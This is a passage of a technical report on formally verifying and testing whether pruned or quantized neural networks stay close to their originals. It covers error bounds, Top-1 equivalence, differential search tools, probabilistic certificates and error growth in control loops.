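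The right side is never positive, and the added terms are never negative, so 0.04y² − 0.04 can't be positive. This proves ε = 0.2, which here equals D.

The work lies in finding the multipliers, 0.04 and 0.08 in this case. A semidefinite program does this for all the constraints at once. It looks for multipliers that keep the whole quadratic expression negative and, at the same time, makes the bound as small as possible. The bound has the form

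‖f(x) − g(x′)‖² ≤ γ + γ₁‖x‖² + γ₂‖x′‖² + γ₃‖x − x′‖²

in the L2 norm, where x′ is the rounded input that g receives. The program minimizes a weighted sum of the four γ values. Unlike ε in QEBVerif, this bound can include the rounding of the input itself. The same method works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which satisfy quadratic constraints of their own. The price is some looseness, because the combined inequality has to hold even for combinations of values that no input can produce.

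Li, Drummond and Duncan tested the method on random networks with one input, one output and 10 neurons in each hidden layer. To make g, they cut the weights, biases and inputs to multiples of 0.25. They did not round the hidden values and ignored clipping, so these results don't cover full quantization. They report the logarithm of the squared bound divided by the squared difference. Converted to ordinary ratios, the averages over 100 networks of each depth are:

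| Hidden layers | Bound ÷ difference, average input | Bound ÷ difference, closest input | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 7.0 | 88 |

The ratio for the average input exaggerates how loose the bound is, because it includes inputs on which f and g almost agree. The smallest ratio is more useful, because if the bound is at least 7 times the difference at every tested input, then ε is at least 7 times the largest difference found. Li, Drummond and Duncan describe the largest bound and the largest observed error as close in their plot for two hidden layers, but in the table they differ by a factor of at least 2.5 for networks of that depth.

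Network size is the bigger obstacle, because the run time grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons and the memory with the fourth. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the run time by 64 and the memory by 16. The largest networks in the table have 40 hidden neurons, while QEBVerif's interval methods proved some bounds for a network with 4,096.

The semidefinite program doesn't pair neurons, so it can also compare f with a pruned network. In one test, Li, Drummond and Duncan set the weights of the 8 weakest neurons in a 20-neuron network to zero. They point out that removing the neurons altogether would work too.

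### Placeholders for removed neurons

When pruning deletes a neuron, the next layer of g has fewer inputs than the same layer of f, so their weight matrices can no longer be subtracted. In SimCert, Li and colleagues put the neuron back into g as a placeholder that has its original weights from f but always outputs zero. These weights therefore have no effect on g, and the weight difference between the networks becomes zero everywhere, provided the remaining weights have not been retrained.

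The placeholder doesn't change what g computes, so it introduces no error by itself. But the difference at that position is now the whole output of f's neuron. In the earlier example, the undecided neuron has a sum between −10 and 10 in f, and its rounded copy in g stays within 0.1 of it. NeuroDiff's tilted planes enclose that difference in a band 0.1 wide. If g contains a placeholder instead, nothing in g cancels the uncertainty in f's neuron, so the tool has to enclose max(0, p) itself, and the usual band is 5 wide.

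The loss is smaller when f's neuron is nearly always off. In the hidden-neuron example, the neuron c is zero on all of [0.5, 1], so replacing it with a placeholder is exact there. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, start from this idea and use verification to find neurons that f doesn't need. They remove only those neurons, so the smaller network is equivalent to f, either exactly or within a chosen tolerance.

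Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built VeriPrune to check networks after neurons have been removed. It uses interval analysis and verified 1,067 of 1,272 properties (83.9 percent). Its first bounds can be loose. In a sample run from the tool's code repository, RM2PT's *VeriPrune*, the first pass on an ACAS Xu network and its pruned copy gave bounds between 578 and 770 for the five outputs, although the scores range only from −0.5 to 0.5. The tool proved ε = 0.05 after 2,619 splits of the input region, which took 2.4 seconds.

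Splitting can't help when the difference is real, as it was in about half of VeryDiff's queries on pruned ACAS Xu networks. One of VeriPrune's scripts removes a single neuron from the first hidden layer, and another removes a share of the neurons in every hidden layer, so VeriPrune's success rate depends on which kind of pruning the properties cover.

### How hard quantized networks are to verify

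In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that rounding usually doesn't make verification fundamentally harder, even though it makes a network's output jump. They study the problem of deciding whether some input that meets one set of conditions leads to an output that meets another. If the conditions are linear, such as "the first score is above 0.5", this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with exact arithmetic. It stays NP-complete when the network uses fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary places, or floating-point numbers.

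The reason is that a suitable input is short enough to write down, and running the network on it checks the answer. The theorems concern single networks, but the same argument applies to the problem QEBVerif addresses, since a counterexample there is a short list of whole numbers.

Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE contains harder problems than NP, so the result suggested that quantization makes the problem harder. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute the extra difficulty to the conditions, which could refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs.

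Even with such conditions, the problem is NP-complete only if the network's weights are already in the quantized format. It becomes harder when the input gives exact weights and specifies the number format separately, since a few digits can then specify a format whose numbers are a million bits long. The problem is then PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers with a fixed exponent width. For general floating-point numbers it is at least as hard, and its exact complexity is open.

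Two problems in the same class can take very different amounts of time. Huang and colleagues compared four quantized MNIST networks with their originals and found that verification left more cases undecided for the quantized versions. This suggests rounded arithmetic is harder to verify in practice, even with linear conditions.

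## When a numerical difference changes the decision

A classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, and many controllers pick actions the same way. A tiny difference in scores can therefore change the choice, as in the earlier example where the probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 swapped places. A large difference can also leave the choice unchanged. If g adds 100 to each of f's scores, the networks differ by 100 in L∞ but always make the same choice.

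### The margin rule

Suppose f scores class k highest. Its lead over a rival class j, also called the margin, is f_k(x) − f_j(x). If compression moves each score by at most ε, the lead shrinks most when k loses ε and j gains ε:

g_k(x) − g_j(x) ≥ f_k(x) − f_j(x) − 2ε

If f's top score leads the next one by more than 2ε, g chooses the same class. For example, if f's scores are 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the lead is 1.5. When ε = 0.6, the lead exceeds 2ε = 1.2, so g also chooses the first class. When ε = 0.8, the lead is less than 2ε = 1.6, and g could return 3.2, 3.3 and 1.0 and choose the second class.

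The rule also works from g to f. A device that runs only g can check g's lead, and if that lead exceeds 2ε, f would have made the same choice.

The factor of 2 applies to L∞. An L1 bound limits the sum of the two changes, so a lead of more than ε is enough. For L2, the lead must exceed √2·ε. In the earlier hidden-neuron example, D was 3 in L∞, 6 in L1 and about 4.24 in L2, and all three give a threshold of 6. At x = 0.45, B led by 5.8 in f's output, just short of the threshold, and g chose A.

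A proof that compression leaves the decision unchanged must bound the change in every class's score, because a score with no bound could rise enough to overtake the top one. The proofs from ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and QEBVerif each bound only one score, so they are not enough on their own, whereas VeryDiff's proofs of full ε-equivalence bound all of them.

The decision can stay the same even when the lead is below the threshold. In the two-input network from the start of this report, the first score exceeds the second by 3h₁ + h₂. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, this lead is always positive, so f always chooses the first class. Removing the weight from x₂ to the first neuron changes the scores by up to 2, but the lead is still 3h₁ + h₂ and remains positive. The networks are therefore Top-1 equivalent on these inputs. The margin rule can't show this, because it requires a lead of more than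 4 and f's lead at (1, 0) is 2.

### Transferring robustness results

A network is robust around an input if no change to that input, up to a given size, makes its answer wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, use the margin rule to transfer robustness results from a pruned network g to the original f. They convert verification problems into a form that can run on Ising machines, special hardware that searches over many two-state units called spins. Pruning helps because spins are scarce and a pruned network needs fewer of them.

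Here the lead is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the answer is wrong. Over a box of inputs, the smallest lead of f is within 2ε of the smallest lead of g. Suppose ε = 0.4:

| What a verifier finds for g | What follows for f |
|---|---|
| The lead is at least 1.5 everywhere in the box | The lead is at least 0.7, so f is robust |
| The lead is −1 at some input | The lead there is at most −0.2, so f is not robust |
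| The smallest lead is 0.5 | The smallest lead is between −0.3 and 1.3, so the question stays open |

The same calculation gives lower and upper bounds on f's certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which it is provably right and robust. If the results for g prove f robust on 70 of 100 images and not robust on 12, f's certified accuracy is between 70 and 88 percent. Because the inequality is symmetric, an engineer who has verified f can also transfer its results to g.

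All of this requires a value for ε, and Li, Liu and colleagues give a formula for it. For each pruned layer, the formula multiplies the size of the weight change by the largest value that can enter the layer and by the sizes of all later layers in g. The size of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. In the two-input network, the removed weight is 1, the inputs are at most 1 and the output layer has size 3, so the formula gives ε = 3, while the true D is 2. The bound can become much looser in deeper networks. If every layer has size 10, the formula multiplies a change in the first of five layers by 10,000. Their experiments do not test the transfer, so they do not show how often ε is small enough to be useful.

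*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the proof for f instead of its final result. A verifier that treats each neuron as on or off has to rule out many combinations of these states. An unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that can't all hold together, can rule out many of them at once. Many of f's cores remained valid in quantized networks, which suggests that rounding left most neuron states unchanged. Pruning reduced the similarity to f more than quantization did and made the search slower.

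Finding a weakness in the original network f does not require ε. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) uses a pruned network as a stand-in for f when searching for small input changes that alter f's answer. Running f on a candidate input shows whether the answer changes. If the search finds no such input, that doesn't prove f is robust.

### Checking Top-1 equivalence directly

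A tool can also check directly whether the two networks choose the same class. *CEG4N* (2022) writes Top-1 equivalence between a network and its quantized copy as logical constraints. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* divides the inputs by the class f chooses. Where f scores class k highest, it computes the largest value of g_j(x) − g_k(x) for each other class j. If all these values are negative, g also chooses k there. With ten classes, this can take 90 optimizations for every piece of the input set. In the two-input example, f always chooses the first class, so one optimization is enough. The largest value is −1.5, at the input (0.5, 0), which proves Top-1 equivalence.

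To prove that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, Teuber and colleagues built two networks, f and g, from the known hard problem of deciding whether any input to a network satisfies a list of strict inequalities. f always scores A higher than B by 2. g computes a number d that is negative exactly when the input satisfies every inequality, and it gives A the score d and B the score −d. So g chooses B, and so differs from f, exactly when all the inequalities hold. A tool that could always decide whether f and g are Top-1 equivalent could therefore also solve the original problem.

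Top-1 equivalence can often be proved where ε-equivalence cannot. On the pruned and retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved Top-1 equivalence for 1,401 of 2,400 queries and ε-equivalence for 484 of 3,200, though the ε-equivalence queries also included some larger regions.

### Why following the difference does not help

VeryDiff did slightly better on Top-1 equivalence without its difference zonotopes. On those 2,400 queries, it proved equivalence in 1,433 and found 152 counterexamples without them, compared with 1,401 and 131 with them. The median query that both versions solved also took about a quarter longer with the difference zonotopes.

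Teuber and colleagues explain this geometrically. They take the region of f's possible outputs and cut it off at the line where classes k and j have equal scores, keeping the side where k scores at least as high as j. Shifting every point of this region by every difference that the bound allows gives the region where g's outputs could be. Points on the line can move across it, so the shifted region includes outputs where g scores j above k.

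Suppose compression changes the lead of k over j by at most 0.5. Top-1 equivalence includes inputs where f's lead is zero, and for those the bound allows g's lead to be −0.5. A tighter bound of 0.01 still allows −0.01, so only the separate analysis of g can complete the proof. If the property covered only inputs where f's lead is at least 0.6, g's lead would be at least 0.1 and the difference bound would be enough.

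Teuber and colleagues argue that this limit applies however the sets are represented, as long as the bound allows the lead to fall. Splitting the input region helps only in pieces where f's lead stays well above zero.

Top-1 equivalence is usually false on a large region, because for it to hold, pruning would have to leave every decision boundary in the region exactly where it was. If f switches from A to B at x = 0.65 and g switches at x = 0.66, they disagree between those points.

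### Requiring agreement only where f is confident

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, which requires g to choose the same class only where f's confidence is at least τ. The confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x))

If class k has a confidence of at least τ, any rival has at most 1 − τ. The ratio between the two is at least τ/(1 − τ), and taking logarithms gives

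f_k(x) − f_j(x) ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ))

For τ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.20. This supplies the gap that the difference bound needs. By the margin rule, any ε below half the gap is enough:

| Confidence τ | Smallest possible lead in f | Margin rule works for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.45 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 16.12 | 8.06 |

VeryDiff's 352 proofs of ε = 1 on pruned MNIST networks therefore also guarantee the same digit wherever f's confidence is above about 0.88.

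VeryDiff can sometimes prove the property even when ε is too large for the margin rule. It combines the required lead in f with the linear expressions for f, g and their difference, and looks for the input at which a rival does best in g.

With two classes, a lead of 2.20 is equivalent to a confidence of 0.9. With five classes, all four rivals can be 2.20 behind, which leaves the top class with a confidence of only 9/13, or about 0.69. A tool that uses the lead therefore checks some inputs that the property does not cover. Its proofs remain valid, but it may find a disagreement at an input where f's confidence is below τ.

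### Particle jets at CERN

Teuber and colleagues tested the property on networks that sort particle jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, into five classes. Small networks like these could eventually help filter data at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the first filter has strict time limits. The team trained four networks with 16 inputs and 40 to 160 hidden neurons, then produced 40 pruned networks by removing 10 to 50 percent of the neurons and retraining briefly. For each pruned network, they tried five input boxes, from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations in every input, and eight values of τ, from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

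Of the 1,600 queries, 1,427 had a counterexample, an input where f was confident enough and g chose another class. Seventeen of the 40 pruned networks had lost at least 18 points of accuracy, but they account for only 680 queries. The other 23 networks had lost at most 1.1 points, yet at least 747 of their 920 queries (81 percent) must have had a counterexample. The boxes allow any combination of the 16 inputs, so some counterexamples may not resemble any real jet.

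VeryDiff proved 77 queries within ten minutes each, and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Difference zonotopes, which track the difference between the two networks, explain only a small part of this gap, since VeryDiff proved 73 queries without them. They did speed up some proofs, by a factor of up to 677 for τ = 0.99. For one lightly pruned network, VeryDiff proved agreement at τ = 0.9 in 300 seconds with difference zonotopes, but without them it had covered only 19 percent of the input region after ten minutes.

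Teuber and colleagues pruned networks that classify rice into two classes, but did not retrain them. Tracking the difference between each pruned network and its original raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236.

A guarantee at a lower τ is stronger because it covers more inputs. α,β-CROWN proved a guarantee for only 10 of the 40 jet networks. VeryDiff proved one at a lower τ for seven of these. For the other three, both tools succeeded only at τ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which covers only inputs where f gives all classes but the top one a combined probability of at most one ten-millionth. Teuber and colleagues call this an extremely limited guarantee.

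### What the confidence condition leaves out

If f never reaches the confidence τ in a region, the property holds there for any g. The hidden-neuron example shows this if the two networks swap roles, so that f is the simple network with scores 0.65 and x, and g is the one with the hidden neuron. On [0, 1], f's lead is never more than 0.65, so its confidence never exceeds 0.66. For τ = 0.9, the property therefore covers no inputs, and g passes even though it chooses B by 5.8 points at x = 0.45. With the networks in their usual roles, the property correctly fails at that input. A proof for a high τ means little unless f often reaches that confidence on realistic inputs.

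Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of f's scores by ten changes none of its choices, but with two classes it raises a lead of 0.5 to 5 and a confidence of 0.62 to 0.993. Calibration, which adjusts a network so that its confidence matches how often it is right, can make τ more meaningful. Teuber and colleagues treat f and its confidence as trustworthy, but if f is confidently wrong, the property requires g to make the same mistake.

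A device that runs only g can't check whether f would have been confident. If an engineer has a proven ε, the device can apply the margin rule to g's lead instead.

The most serious gap is at inputs where f is unsure. As the flips in language models showed, these are often the inputs where compression changes the answer. A classifier may be able to pass such inputs to a person, but a controller usually has to act at once. If a driving network's scores for braking and continuing are almost equal, f can brake and g can continue without violating a guarantee for τ = 0.9.

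## Searching for disagreements and bounding how often they occur

When a verifier can't prove that a compressed network stays close to the original, a developer can instead search for disagreements, which are inputs that f and g assign to different classes. Another option is to bound how often the outputs of f and g differ by more than a tolerance.

### Searching near the decision boundary

A network and its quantized copy usually have almost the same decision boundaries, so the inputs on which they disagree lie in thin strips along those boundaries. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) therefore searches for inputs where a network's two highest scores are nearly tied. It starts from an image that both networks classify alike and adds random noise to make 1,000 variants. A genetic algorithm then favors variants with a small gap between the two scores, mixes the pixels of two of them,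 and changes some pixels at random. It repeats this until the two networks disagree on a variant or time runs out. A limit on the change to any pixel keeps the variants close to the starting image.

DiffChaser finds disagreements even when compression is very mild. Xie and Ma's team rounded 1 percent of the weights in each of three small image classifiers from 32 to 16 bits. Given two minutes per starting image, DiffChaser found a disagreement for 82 to 95 percent of the images. When at least half of the weights were rounded, it succeeded for every image. DeepXplore, an earlier tool that follows gradients, never succeeded for more than 21 percent.

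DiffChaser also found disagreements when software converted a network to another format without quantizing it. Its searches succeeded for 4 to 18 percent of the starting images with TensorFlow Lite and 85 to 100 percent with Apple's CoreML. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, instead tested ordinary inputs on 34 full-precision conversions made with current software, and none changed a single answer on 7,854 images or, for a text model, 1,938 sentences. Newer software may explain part of the difference, but a search also reaches inputs that no test set contains.

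### Finding disagreements in 25 tries

DiffChaser runs thousands of images through both networks for each disagreement it finds. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DFLARE, a tool that changes one image at a time by altering pixels, adding noise or blurring. DFLARE compares the probabilities that f and g give to their top class. If these were 0.90 and 0.88 before a change and are 0.85 and 0.78 after it, the gap has grown from 0.02 to 0.07, so DFLARE continues from the new image. When the gap stays about the same, it favors images that produce new outputs. It also learns which kinds of change tend to help and uses them more often.

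Tian and colleagues tested DFLARE and DiffChaser from 500 starting images on each of 21 pairs of original and compressed networks, which covered pruning, quantization and distillation. DFLARE found a disagreement from every image. It needed 25 tries and half a second on average, compared with 3,643 tries and 52 seconds for DiffChaser when it succeeded. On three large classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, DiffChaser found a disagreement within three minutes from only 12 to 21 percent of the images.

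On those classifiers, DiffChaser found no disagreement starting from about four in five images, although DFLARE found one from every image. An empty search therefore doesn't show that f and g agree. Small design choices also affect how often a search succeeds. DFLARE's success rate on two quantized digit classifiers fell from 100 percent to about 40 percent when its preference for new outputs was removed.

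DFLARE's success rate of 100 percent doesn't mean that disagreements are common. On three of the pairs, the original and compressed networks disagreed on at most 0.62 percent of the ordinary test images. DFLARE keeps pixel values valid but doesn't limit how much it changes the starting image, so some of its images may never occur in use.

Since DFLARE always finds a disagreement, Tian and colleagues suggest measuring how many tries it needs. When they slightly changed between 10 and 50 percent of a network's weights, the number of tries fell almost in proportion to the share changed. They also made 13 copies of one network, pruning a different layer in each. All 13 were within 0.1 points of the original's accuracy, but disagreements were much harder to find when the pruned layer was near the output.

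Later tools look for more varied inputs. *DiverGet* (2022) found more disagreements than DiffChaser on satellite-type images with many color bands, although DiffChaser sometimes found its first disagreement sooner. *DiffGAN* (2025) uses a generative network to create new images instead of altering existing ones. It found four times as many disagreements as a leading earlier tool in the same testing time.

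Rane's method uses unaltered images. From 2,000 training images, it picks the 200 on which f's two highest probabilities are closest and checks every converted copy on them. One 8-bit copy of the classifier ResNet-50 changed its answer on 51 of these 200 images, but on only 10 of 200 random ones. The chosen images exposed all 40 copies that changed at least 0.5 percent of answers on the full image set, while the random images missed two. In copies that had lost a lot of accuracy, many confident answers also changed, so near-ties no longer showed where most of the changes were.

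### What a found difference proves

A search gives a lower bound on D, and a proof gives an upper bound. In the fully quantized example from QEBVerif, x₁ runs from 6 to 12 and x₂ from 3 to 9, and the proven upper bound ε is 0.245. At the input (9, 6), f and g differ by 0.067, so D is between 0.067 and 0.245. These bounds don't show whether the networks stay within a tolerance of 0.1.

Suppose a simple search starts at (9, 6) and moves to a neighboring input only if the difference there is larger. It stops immediately because all eight neighbors have smaller differences. But the difference at (6, 8), three steps away, is 0.152, so the networks violate the tolerance. Finding that input narrows the range for D to 0.152–0.245.

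An input on which the two networks choose different classes can give a weak lower bound on D. In a typical case from Rane's tests, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12. In the 8-bit copy, these became 0.12 and 0.16. The predicted class changed, but the lower bound from this image is only 0.04 when D is measured on the probabilities. A search for near-ties tends to find such cases. To raise the lower bound, a search should look for the largest difference between the two networks' outputs instead.

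### Counting disagreements in random samples

Random sampling can bound how often f and g disagree. If n independent draws contain no disagreement, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For Rane's 7,854 images, this gives a bound of 0.04 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 draws without a disagreement.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCerDCL* that if two networks disagree on 1 percent of inputs, 100 random draws will contain no disagreement 37 percent of the time. Their tool checks whether a compiler, which rearranges a network's calculations to make it faster, has changed the network's answers. It draws random variations of one input and runs the original and compiled networks on each. It stops as soon as the evidence shows that the rate of disagreement is below a chosen limit or clearly above it. Checking after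 every draw creates many chances to stop on a misleading run of results, so the tool uses confidence limits that remain valid however often it checks.

With a limit of 0.1 percent, ProCerDCL accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided. Compiling changes a network less than pruning or quantization usually does, but the same test works for any f and g that a developer can run.

The test has to count disagreements, because gains and losses can cancel in a test for changed accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a quantized chat model answered 198 geography questions. It got 34 right that the original got wrong, and 34 wrong that the original got right. McNemar's test, which compares these two numbers, gave no evidence of a change in accuracy.

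### From linear bounds to a certified share

SimCert, the tool by Li and colleagues, certifies that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for at least a fraction γ of the inputs in X. This fraction is proven rather than estimated from a sample, although they call γ a confidence level.

SimCert follows the difference through the layers much as NeuroDiff does, with placeholders for removed neurons. At the output, it has two linear functions that enclose the difference:

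L(x) ≤ f(x) − g(x) ≤ U(x)

The two networks' outputs can differ by more than the tolerance ε only where U(x) > ε or L(x) < −ε. The tolerance therefore holds on at least a fraction 1 − P(U(x) > ε) − P(L(x) < −ε) of inputs.

In Li and colleagues' example, x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the tolerance ε is 0.5, and the bounds are

L(x) = 0.09x − 0.45,  U(x) = 0.03x + 0.40

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean. If all of its values lie in a range of width K, the probability that it exceeds its mean by at least t is at most

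exp(−2t²/K²)

L(x) has a mean of −0.45, so it must fall t = 0.05 below its mean to reach −0.5. Its range has width K = 0.18, and the inequality bounds the probability of such a fall at 85.7 percent. For U(x), t is 0.10 and K is 0.06, which gives a bound of 0.4 percent. The certified share is therefore 1 − 0.857 − 0.004 = 0.139.

This is low because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the width of the range. It has to allow for the most spread-out case, in which half of the values lie at each end and the variance is K²/4. For L(x), that would be 0.0081. But x is spread evenly, so the variance of L(x) is only K²/12, or 0.0027. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance σ²:

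exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3))

where M is the largest distance from the mean. If σ² were K²/4 and the term with M were missing, this would be Hoeffding's formula. A lower variance makes the denominator smaller, the exponent more negative and the probability lower. For L(x), the denominator falls from 0.0162 to 0.0084:

| | L(x) below −0.5 | U(x) above 0.5 | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | at most 85.7% | at most 0.4% | 0.139 |
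| Bernstein | at most 74.3% | at most 2.1% | 0.236 |
| Exact calculation | 22.2% | 0% | 0.778 |

Bernstein's inequality does worse for U(x), where t is more than three times M and the extra term dominates. The certified share rises from 0.139 to 0.236, an increase of 70 percent. The paper describes this rise as 11.3 percent, which is the relative fall in the uncertified share.

Both inequalities add much more slack than the linear bounds do. U(x) never exceeds 0.43, and L(x) is below −0.5 only for x below −0.556, so the same bounds certify 77.8 percent of the inputs. This percentage is easy to calculate with one input variable but much harder with hundreds. *BaB-prob* (2025), a tool for single networks, estimates such probabilities by sampling, with a chance of error below 1 in 10,000 on nearly all problems.

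Splitting the input region also helps. In the example, every x from −0.5 to 1 meets the tolerance, which certifies 75 percent of the inputs without any inequality. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to find roughly where a single network's output becomes unsafe, and splits the region there. The pieces it proves entirely safe or entirely unsafe give a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output.

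### SimCert's results

Li and colleagues compared SimCert with *PROVEN* (2018), which introduced the approach based on Hoeffding's inequality for single networks. For a given tolerance and share, they looked for the largest certified radius, the amount by which each selected pixel may vary around an image. For an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 15 varying pixels, the radius at γ = 99.99 percent was 0.0212 (5.4 gray levels) with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.0324 (8.3 gray levels) with Bernstein's.

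These MNIST results don't include a worst-case radius, which matters with so few pixels. For 15 pixels with equal ranges, Hoeffding's inequality can't give a failure probability below exp(−7.5), or 0.055 percent, until ε is so large that no input can violate it. The same linear bounds therefore prove the tolerance for every input at the radius of 0.0212. The results show that SimCert improves on PROVEN, but they don't show that allowing exceptions gained anything.

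The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, do include worst-case radii, which Li and colleagues computed with NeuroDiff. The network had five layers of 2,048 neurons, and 30 pixels could vary:

| Pruned | ε | Worst case | Hoeffding, 99.99% | Bernstein, 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
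| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

The tolerance also grows with heavier pruning, so the radius doesn't shrink steadily. At 15 percent pruning, allowing exceptions on 0.01 percent of the inputs raises the radius by 19 percent. In 30 dimensions, a box with a 19 percent larger radius has about 200 times the volume.

The formula printed in the paper can't produce this gain. It defines M as the largest deviation of the whole linear bound, which keeps the failure probability above 22 percent until no input can violate the tolerance. The radii presumably come from the standard formula for sums of independent inputs, where M is the largest deviation a single input can cause.

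Li and colleagues used Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities to bound the share of inputs within the tolerance on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Bernstein's inequality gave the narrower range on every network, most clearly at the smallest tolerance, ε = 0.01. They attribute this to the low variance of compression errors. But when inputs are uniformly distributed over ranges of equal width, the variance of a linear bound is always a third of what Hoeffding's inequality allows for, however similar f and g are. Bernstein's advantage therefore comes largely from the assumed input distribution.

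### Whether to accept exceptions

Li and colleagues argue that a guarantee for every input is often too strict, since a developer may discard an efficient network because of one rare bad input, with no practical benefit. A failed proof also doesn't show whether the network exceeds the tolerance on 0.5 percent of inputs or on 10 percent. Engineers also often state requirements as probabilities. The particle-jet networks give this argument some support, since some of the counterexamples that ruled out a proof may not have resembled any real jet.

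The main objection is that γ is a share of an assumed distribution, usually uniform, while real inputs cluster. For example, if a controller has five inputs and each normally stays within an interval covering 15 percent of its range, normal inputs occupy less than 0.008 percent (0.15⁵) of the whole box. A certificate for 99.99 percent of the box leaves out 0.01 percent, so the networks could differ by more than ε on every input the controller normally receives. A worst-case bound avoids this problem because it holds for any distribution on X.

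SimCert's inequalities also assume that the inputs vary independently, but neighboring pixels and related sensor readings usually rise and fall together. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, their sum exceeds 1.8 in 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent if they are always equal. Sampling avoids this problem if a developer can draw from realistic inputs, but the guarantee is then only as good as the match between the sample and the inputs the network receives in actual use.

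Even with the right distribution, rare exceptions can occur often when a network runs continuously. Li and colleagues mention 99.99 percent as a possible requirement for aviation. At that level, a controller that makes 100 decisions a second would still exceed the tolerance about 36 times an hour on average. The certificate doesn't limit how large the difference is at those moments, which may be when a wrong action is most dangerous.

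## How a small output difference grows in a control loop

A controller and the system it steers form a closed loop, in which each action changes the controller's next input. ε-equivalence compares f and g on the same input, but in a closed loop only their first input is guaranteed to be the same. Suppose two identical cars set off from the same point, one steered by f and the other by g. After one step the cars are in slightly different places, so the networks receive different inputs from then on.

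A system whose state is a single number x shows what can happen next. At each step it adds the controller's output u to its state, so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). The two controllers are

f(x) = −0.5x,  g(x) = −0.5x + 0.1

Given the same input, their outputs always differ by 0.1. If both loops start at x = 1, f takes the state to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while g takes it to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The gap between the states grows from 0.1 to 0.15 and 0.175 and levels off at 0.2. Reversing the sign of the first term gives f(x) = 0.5x and g(x) = 0.5x + 0.1. The outputs still differ by 0.1 on the same input, so ε is unchanged, but the gap between the states is 0.475 after three steps and 11.3 after ten.

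### Comparing outputs on different inputs

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, propose a measure that allows the inputs to differ. They call f and g (L, ε)-conformant on X if

‖f(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ + ε  for all x and x′ in X

For example, if L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the outputs for two inputs that are 2 apart can be at most 1.1 apart. When x and x′ are equal, the condition is the same as ε-equivalence.

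Linear controllers show where the two terms come from. If f(x) = Wx + b and g(x) = (W + V)x + c, then

f(x) − g(x′) = W(x − x′) − Vx′ + b − c

The first part grows with the distance between the inputs, at a rate of at most L. The rest comes from the difference between the controllers and is at most ε.

An engineer who has already proved an error bound ε for a compressed network can reuse it here. Suppose f's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Then f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most L‖x − x′‖, and f(x′) and g(x′) differ by at most ε, so f and g are (L, ε)-conformant. Multiplying the norms of f's weight matrices gives a valid L, but it is usually much larger than necessary.

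### Deriving the growth bound

Habeeb and colleagues study linear systems of the form x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the controller's command u. Let x be the state of the loop with f and x′ the state of the loop with g. Subtracting one loop from the other gives

x(k+1) − x′(k+1) = A(x(k) − x′(k)) + B(f(x(k)) − g(x′(k)))

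Write d(k) for the distance between the two states. Conformance limits the difference between the commands to L·d(k) + ε, so

d(k+1) ≤ (‖A‖ + ‖B‖L)·d(k) + ‖B‖ε

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Let h stand for ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L. The loops start in the same state, so d(1) is at most ‖B‖ε and d(2) at most (1 + h)‖B‖ε. After k steps,

d(k) ≤ ‖B‖ε(1 + h + … + hᵏ⁻¹) = ‖B‖ε(hᵏ − 1)/(h − 1)

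If h is 1, the bound grows steadily and equals k‖B‖ε. If h is less than 1, the bound never exceeds ‖B‖ε/(1 − h).

### A bound of 30,000 for a rocket

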